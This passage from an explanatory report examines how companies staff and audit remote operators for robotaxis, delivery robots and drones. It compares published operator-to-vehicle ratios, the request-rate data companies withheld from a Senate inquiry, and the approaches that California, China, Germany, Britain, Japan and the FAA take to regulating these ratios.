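Saketos and colleagues tested the method that used a plain average of past reviews by running the same simulation 100 times with the smallest language model and the competition mathematics questions. The extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that escalated fewer queries tended to cost more. In the high-cost runs, a few lucky results had ended the reviews of a confidence level too soon.

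A pessimistic estimate makes this much less likely, but the algorithm still assumes that accuracy stays the same. After a software update or the first snow of winter, reviews from before the change could keep a confidence level above the threshold even though accuracy at that level is now too low. Another method in the comparison randomly escalates some queries that it would otherwise accept, with a probability that falls from 50 percent at first to 2 percent by the ten-thousandth query. A company whose software keeps changing would do better to keep checking a constant share of these queries.

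In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions a day, a system with a threshold of 0.95 makes 8,800 decisions alone and gets 90 wrong. Checking a random 1 percent of the 8,800 adds 88 reviews a day to the existing 1,200. In thirty days the reviewers would find about 27 errors, enough to estimate that between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of the automatic decisions are wrong.

Checking only the decisions just above the threshold, where the error rate is highest, can miss most of the errors. In the example, the 800 decisions with scores between 0.95 and 0.97 contain 32 errors, or one in 25, while the 8,000 with higher scores contain 58, or one in 138. A company can check a tenth of the first group and a hundredth of the second, then estimate the total by counting each error it finds as ten in the first group and a hundred in the second.

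Random checks cannot measure very rare errors. Even if 3,000 checks find no dangerous mistake, the true rate could be as high as one in a thousand, which is far too high for a mistake that might kill someone. For those errors, a company also needs to investigate complaints, near misses and cases where another sensor or a later car gave a different result.

Reviewers can work from recordings, so the checks don't have to delay a machine and can wait until operators are less busy. But the company must choose the sample without regard to the queue. If it selects decisions only from quiet hours, it will learn nothing about the errors made during a rush, when a threshold that depends on the backlog lets the most errors through. The sample must also include machines that never asked for help. Tesla's letter to Markey describes random audits of requests for help, which can reveal an operator's wrong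 answer but not a car's failure to ask when it should have.

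## Supervisor ratios in service and in law

Few companies have published how many machines each of their operators serves, and lawmakers who want to set a limit have little other evidence. The published figures also do not all measure the same thing. One company divides its whole fleet by the number of operators on duty, another counts only the machines that one person watches, and a third gives a target it has not yet reached.

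### Waymo's 70 operators

In February 2026, Waymo announced that it had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one operator for every 43 vehicles. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* notes that the company had kept such numbers confidential until then. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey still lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, although it gives both numbers.

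A supervisor ratio should count only machines in service, but the 3,000 vehicles include any that are charging, under repair or parked for the night. Waymo's mileage allows a rough correction. Its cars together drive over four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles every hour. If a car on the road averages 15 miles an hour, including stops, about 1,590 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 23 per operator. The ratio would be 34 per operator at an average of 10 miles an hour, and 17 at 20 miles an hour. It must also change during the day. If Waymo has 70 people on duty at both 4 a.m. and 6 p.m., each has many more cars to serve in the evening.

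Waymo certifies the 70 operators by task, so not all of them can take every request. About half work in the Philippines, but the team that handles collisions and police officers is entirely in the United States. Waymo has not published the size of that team, so readers cannot tell from the overall ratio how many operators could help a car that has just crashed. The count of 70 excludes roadside crews, mechanics and the staff who answer passengers' everyday questions. Waymo calls its remote operators "a relatively small portion" of the people who support the fleet.

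Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* concludes from the figures that nobody can still call the cars remote-controlled, and that they handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. The cars are not remote-controlled, since 70 people cannot drive more than a thousand cars at once. They may also handle the vast majority of situations without requesting input, but the ratio of agents to cars does not show this. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70 percent of the time, they could handle 5,880 requests an hour, or one for every four miles the fleet drives. The cars could be sending even more, because they resolve most requests before anyone answers.

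The fleet has since grown. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown by city that adds up to at least 3,800 robotaxis at the start of September. Waymo has not published a newer count of operators. Dividing 3,800 by the earlier count of 70 gives about 54 robotaxis per operator, which assumes that Waymo added no operators in more than six months.

### Other fleets

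Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that later closed its robotaxi service, disclosed more in 2023 than Waymo did in 2026. CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reports that the company had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive said that the cars received remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. At those rates, an operator would have been busy 30 percent of the time with 15 cars that each needed help 2 percent of the time, and 80 percent of the time with 20 cars that each needed it 4 percent of the time.

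The New York Times had reported a few days earlier that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every vehicle. This ratio and the company's differ by a factor of more than twenty, but both can be true because the newspaper counted the whole operations staff, while Cruise counted only remote assistants.

China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines in December 2023 that let cities allow fully driverless taxis if there is at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and reports that the rule "has since loosened". Consistent with that report, Pony.ai, which runs robotaxis in several Chinese cities, told investors in 2025 that it expected to have 30 cars per remote assistant by the end of the year, ten times the limit in the guidelines. Some of that gap may exist because an assistant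 who answers requests does different work from a safety operator who watches the road.

Tesla has not published a ratio. In its letter to Markey, it names two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but does not say how many people work at either. Aurora, whose driverless trucks run day and night, also names two sites and gives no staff numbers. May Mobility says only that it employs "a relatively small number" of operators.

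For smaller machines, the clearest figures come from Japan. In 2021, Eiheiji began a service in which one remote operator was responsible for three slow automated carts. In 2022, Panasonic began having one person watch four delivery robots in Fujisawa. The ratio can be far higher for drones. In 2016, Intel flew 500 illuminated drones at once in Germany with a single pilot, but they followed a planned routine in empty airspace, so the pilot had almost no individual decisions to make.

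| Date | Fleet | Machines per operator | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Waymo | 43 | All vehicles in the fleet, per remote operator on duty | Waymo |
| 2025 | Pony.ai | 30 | A target for the end of the year, per remote assistant | Pony.ai |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 15–20 | Driverless cars, per remote assistant | CNBC |
| 2022 | Delivery robots in Fujisawa | 4 | Robots that one person watches | Panasonic |
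| 2021 | Carts in Eiheiji | 3 | Carts in one remote operator's charge | Town's service |
| 2016 | Drone light show | 500 | Drones in the air, per pilot | Intel |

The operator in Eiheiji had to watch all three carts, while Waymo's operators wait for requests, so the table does not show that Waymo's cars are ten times as capable as the carts.

### The figures companies withheld

All seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often operators intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The companies give several reasons in their letters, which were published with Interiano's.

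- May Mobility says its rate changes too quickly for past results to be a guide. It adds that companies have no standard way to count, so the numbers "could be misleading".
- Waymo says competitors could use the figures to learn about its engineering progress and its plans for growth.
- Tesla says a full answer would reveal trade secrets that are fundamental to its competitive position.
- Nuro says the details could create security weaknesses or compromise privacy.
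- Aurora says only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.

Motional reports how the mix of its requests has changed but not how many there are. Zoox says that operators are not involved until a car requests help, but does not say how often that happens.

May Mobility's reason is the most persuasive, because the numbers of requests sent, requests opened and answers given can differ widely, but that is an argument for a common definition. The commercial reasons are harder for an outsider to assess. A rival might learn something from a request rate broken down by city and road type. What it would gain from one national average is less clear, and Cruise published a comparable figure in 2023. In its letter, Waymo objects in particular to giving the data in a document that might become public "without legal assurance of proper protections". A regulator could meet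 that objection by keeping the figures confidential, though the public would still not see them.

Markey's office replied that the public deserves to know how often the vehicles depend on people, and that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. It was most concerned about Tesla, because Tesla's operators can drive the car and the company sells a driver-assistance product called "Full Self-Driving" that needs constant supervision. In a letter of March 31, Markey (2026) asked the road safety regulator NHTSA to investigate all remote assistance operations. He conceded that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

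A car that often asks for help may have poor software, or it may have a cautious threshold for asking and plenty of operators. Markey could not have determined which explanation was right from the request rate alone.

### What would make ratios comparable

A ratio of cars to operators means little without knowing how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. The table compares three invented companies that each have 40 cars in service per operator, with the cars averaging 15 miles an hour.

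| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that operators open, per 100 miles | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Average handling time | 20 seconds | 4 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Operator time per car, per hour | 60 seconds | 72 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Share of time operators are busy | 67% | 80% | 7% |

Company A's cars request help ten times as often as Company B's, yet A's operators have more spare time than B's. Company C could serve several times as many cars with the same staff. All three have the same ratio of cars to operators, so the ratio doesn't show these differences, and a ranking by request rate alone would put A last.

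Waiting times would show whether a company has enough operators. An average can hide the worst periods, so the company should also publish the wait that only one request in a hundred exceeds, with separate figures for the busiest hours. The share of requests that a person answers matters too, since it can fall when operators are slow. None of these figures measures whether the answers were right or how often a car failed to ask for help, so a company with short waits and a comfortable ratio could still have cars that pass stopped school buses.

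Waymo's announcement also lets readers calculate miles driven per operator hour, a measure that parked cars don't distort. Its cars drive four million miles a week with 70 operators on duty, or about 340 miles for each hour an operator works. If other companies published the same two numbers, outsiders could at least compare how much driving each operator supports.

### California's rules

California regulates remote operators more than most places do, but its main rules do not set a supervisor ratio. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier draft would have required companies to assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The testing rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 require a company to describe how it assigns requests and "the process for determining how many agents are required to be available".

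This suits fleets with different needs, since a company with few or short requests can justify a small staff. But the requirement concerns the process, and the section on remote assistants sets no maximum wait, so a company could describe a careful method and still have too few people on a Friday evening. The DMV would then have to learn of the problem from complaints, incident reports or its own questions.

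The DMV did set a time limit for answering emergency workers. Since July 2026, a company applying for a permit to test driverless cars has had to certify that it answers calls to its emergency line within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the vehicle's voice link. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, so a recorded message or a general call centre would not qualify. Some dispatchers had waited far longer during the San Francisco blackout.

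A time limit lets a company choose its own ratio as long as calls are answered in time, but no staff of a fixed size can meet a 30-second limit every time. Suppose an emergency line gets an average of six calls an hour, at random, and each takes five minutes on average. Under Erlang's formula, two people would miss the limit on about 9 percent of calls, and three would miss it on about 1 percent. A regulator therefore has to decide how many late answers to allow and whether the limit also applies in a disaster, when many calls arrive together.

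The California DMV requires a permit for each remote driver, but a remote assistant needs only training, certification and a valid driving licence. San Francisco had supported permits for both, according to SFMTA. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that assistants do not perform the driving task and that staff turnover would make permits a burden. Koopman's argument that advice can be a life-and-death driving decision applies here too, since the operator who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was an assistant.

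The California DMV told the state assembly's transportation committee that a foreign licence counts as valid. The committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that this allows companies to use operators abroad. The licence rule does exclude some people a company might want as operators. Motional, for example, told Markey's office that a few of its operators cannot get a licence because of a physical disability.

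Limits on working hours also vary. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour period, like a driver in the cab. The committee notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, and the section on remote assistants includes none. Shift length matters because a tired operator may be less able to supervise 40 cars in the twelfth hour than in the second.

### What California counts

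The new rules end the DMV's "disengagement" reports, which Daw and Goodall used as a stand-in for requests when they estimated staffing. The DMV concluded that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report immobilizations instead, which are stops in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. They also report how long each stop lasted, whether the vehicle blocked emergency workers, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at once.

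These facts are useful for understanding the worst failures, but they don't cover most of an operator's work. A car that waits ten minutes in a lane for advice and then drives on has not been immobilized in the DMV's sense, so the new reports would have left out nearly all the long stops during the San Francisco blackout.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) covers stoppages as well as collisions. Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* reports that companies must describe incidents trip by trip. When the commission authorised pilot services without a driver in the car, it required companies to meet the DMV's rules for remote operators.

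Waymo has objected that the commission's count of stoppages can mislead. When an operator helps a stopped car, it is not always clear without expert review whether the car needed the help. The objection is fair, and it applies to any count of requests. It does not affect handling time, because the operator was busy either way.

### A number in the law

Early versions of SB 1246, a bill by California state senator Dave Cortese, would have set a ratio of remote operators to vehicles. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a minimum of one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles, while a later analysis by the Assembly Transportation Committee gives one for every five. Both versions would also have required the operators to work in the United States and hold a California licence, which would have prevented Waymo's operators in the Philippines from helping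 its cars in California.

According to the fleet sizes Herger lists, Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles in September. If the rule counted all of them, a ratio of one operator to three cars would require at least 700 operators on duty, and one to five would require at least 420. Waymo had one-sixth of that lower number on duty for its entire fleet in February. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, so filling 420 positions would require over 1,700 employees for those two areas.

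Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* argues that a fixed ratio ignores the difference between driving a car remotely and advising it, and is not tied to performance measures such as requests for assistance. The hypothetical fleet of 3,000 machines illustrates the second point. It needs 58 operators to keep waits short on an ordinary day. A rule requiring one operator for every five machines would raise that to 600, and they would be busy 8 percent of the time. The company would still need all 600 if requests fell by half, so the rule would remove one reason to improve the software. Operators with so little to do might also become less alert.

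The same ratio can be too lenient for a fleet that needs a lot of help. If each car needed 12 minutes of an operator's time every hour, five cars would keep one person busy without a break, and the queue of requests would grow even though the company obeyed the law.

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that it would provide spare capacity in an emergency. The 600 operators could handle about eleven times the normal number of requests before waits became noticeable, whereas 58 can handle only 16 percent more than normal. A ratio is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can count the people on a shift and the cars on the road without confidential data. The companies have withheld their request rates, which has made it harder for legislators to write a more precise rule.

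Another version of the bill would instead require enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions at once, according to CalMatters. This would help if a network failed under heavy use, but it would not shorten a queue like the one during the blackout, when too few people were available to answer.

Support for the bill came mainly from concern about stranded cars. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) writes for an association of California cities that existing law does not require companies to send anyone to the scene when a vehicle crashes or blocks a road. The bill would set standards for local technicians as well as remote operators. It passed the Legislature, and Senator Dave Cortese's office announced in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that it was awaiting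 the governor's signature. The announcement predates the governor's decision, so it does not show whether the bill became law.

### Rules elsewhere

The United States had no federal standard for remote assistance when Markey's office published its findings. NHTSA can attach conditions when it exempts a vehicle from safety rules. Zoox says its exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit evidence about the safety of their vehicles and operations for review. The proposal did not prescribe a ratio of vehicles to operators.

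Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires the technical supervisor to assess manoeuvres the vehicle proposes, to switch the vehicle off without delay when necessary, and to contact passengers promptly after it reaches a minimal risk condition. The law does not state how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee. But a supervisor with too many could not act without delay, so the duties imply a limit that depends on how often the vehicles need help. A court or regulator might not discover that a company had exceeded this limit until something had gone wrong.

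Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licences for companies that run vehicles with nobody on board responsible for the driving. It leaves the detailed requirements to regulations and sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Under Japan's rules for driverless services, in force since April 2023, a company submits an operating plan to the local public safety commission and appoints a supervisor, who can work remotely. The commission can consider whether the staffing suits the route, which is easier to judge for three carts on a fixed path than for a thousand taxis across a city.

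The US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small commercial drones forbid anyone to pilot more than one aircraft at a time, but a company can apply for a waiver by showing that the operation would be safe. In August 2025, the agency proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under that proposal, a company with a basic delivery permit could have up to 100 active drones, regardless of how many people supervise them.

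| Jurisdiction | Approach | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|
| California, DMV testing rules (2026) | Company describes how it decides on staffing | No number |
| California, early versions of SB 1246 (2026) | Fixed ratio | At most 3, later 5 |
| US federal rules for road vehicles | No general standard for remote assistance | No number |
| Germany (2021) | Duties that require enough capacity | No number |
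| Britain (2024) | Licence, with details left to regulations | No number in the Act |
| Japan (2023) | Permit based on an operating plan | No national number |
| China, trial guidelines (2023) | Fixed ratio | At most 3 |
| US small drones, Part 107 | Fixed ratio with waivers | 1, unless the agency allows more |

Leaving the ratio out of the law has advantages while the technology is changing quickly. A ratio that seemed cautious in 2023 may leave operators idle for most of the day in 2026, and a legislature can take years to correct it. But without a legal ratio, companies decide how many operators to employ. They save on salaries by employing fewer, while other road users share the delays when a street is blocked.

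The drone rules suggest a compromise for driverless cars. A regulator could start each company at a low ratio and raise it in steps as the company showed that waits stayed short, including at busy times and in emergency drills. The company would have a reason to reduce how often its cars request help, and the regulator would not have to guess the right ratio in advance. But the regulator would need the request rates and waiting times that the companies refused to give Markey. California's DMV can already restrict the size of a company's fleet under the April rules, and that power would fit such a system.
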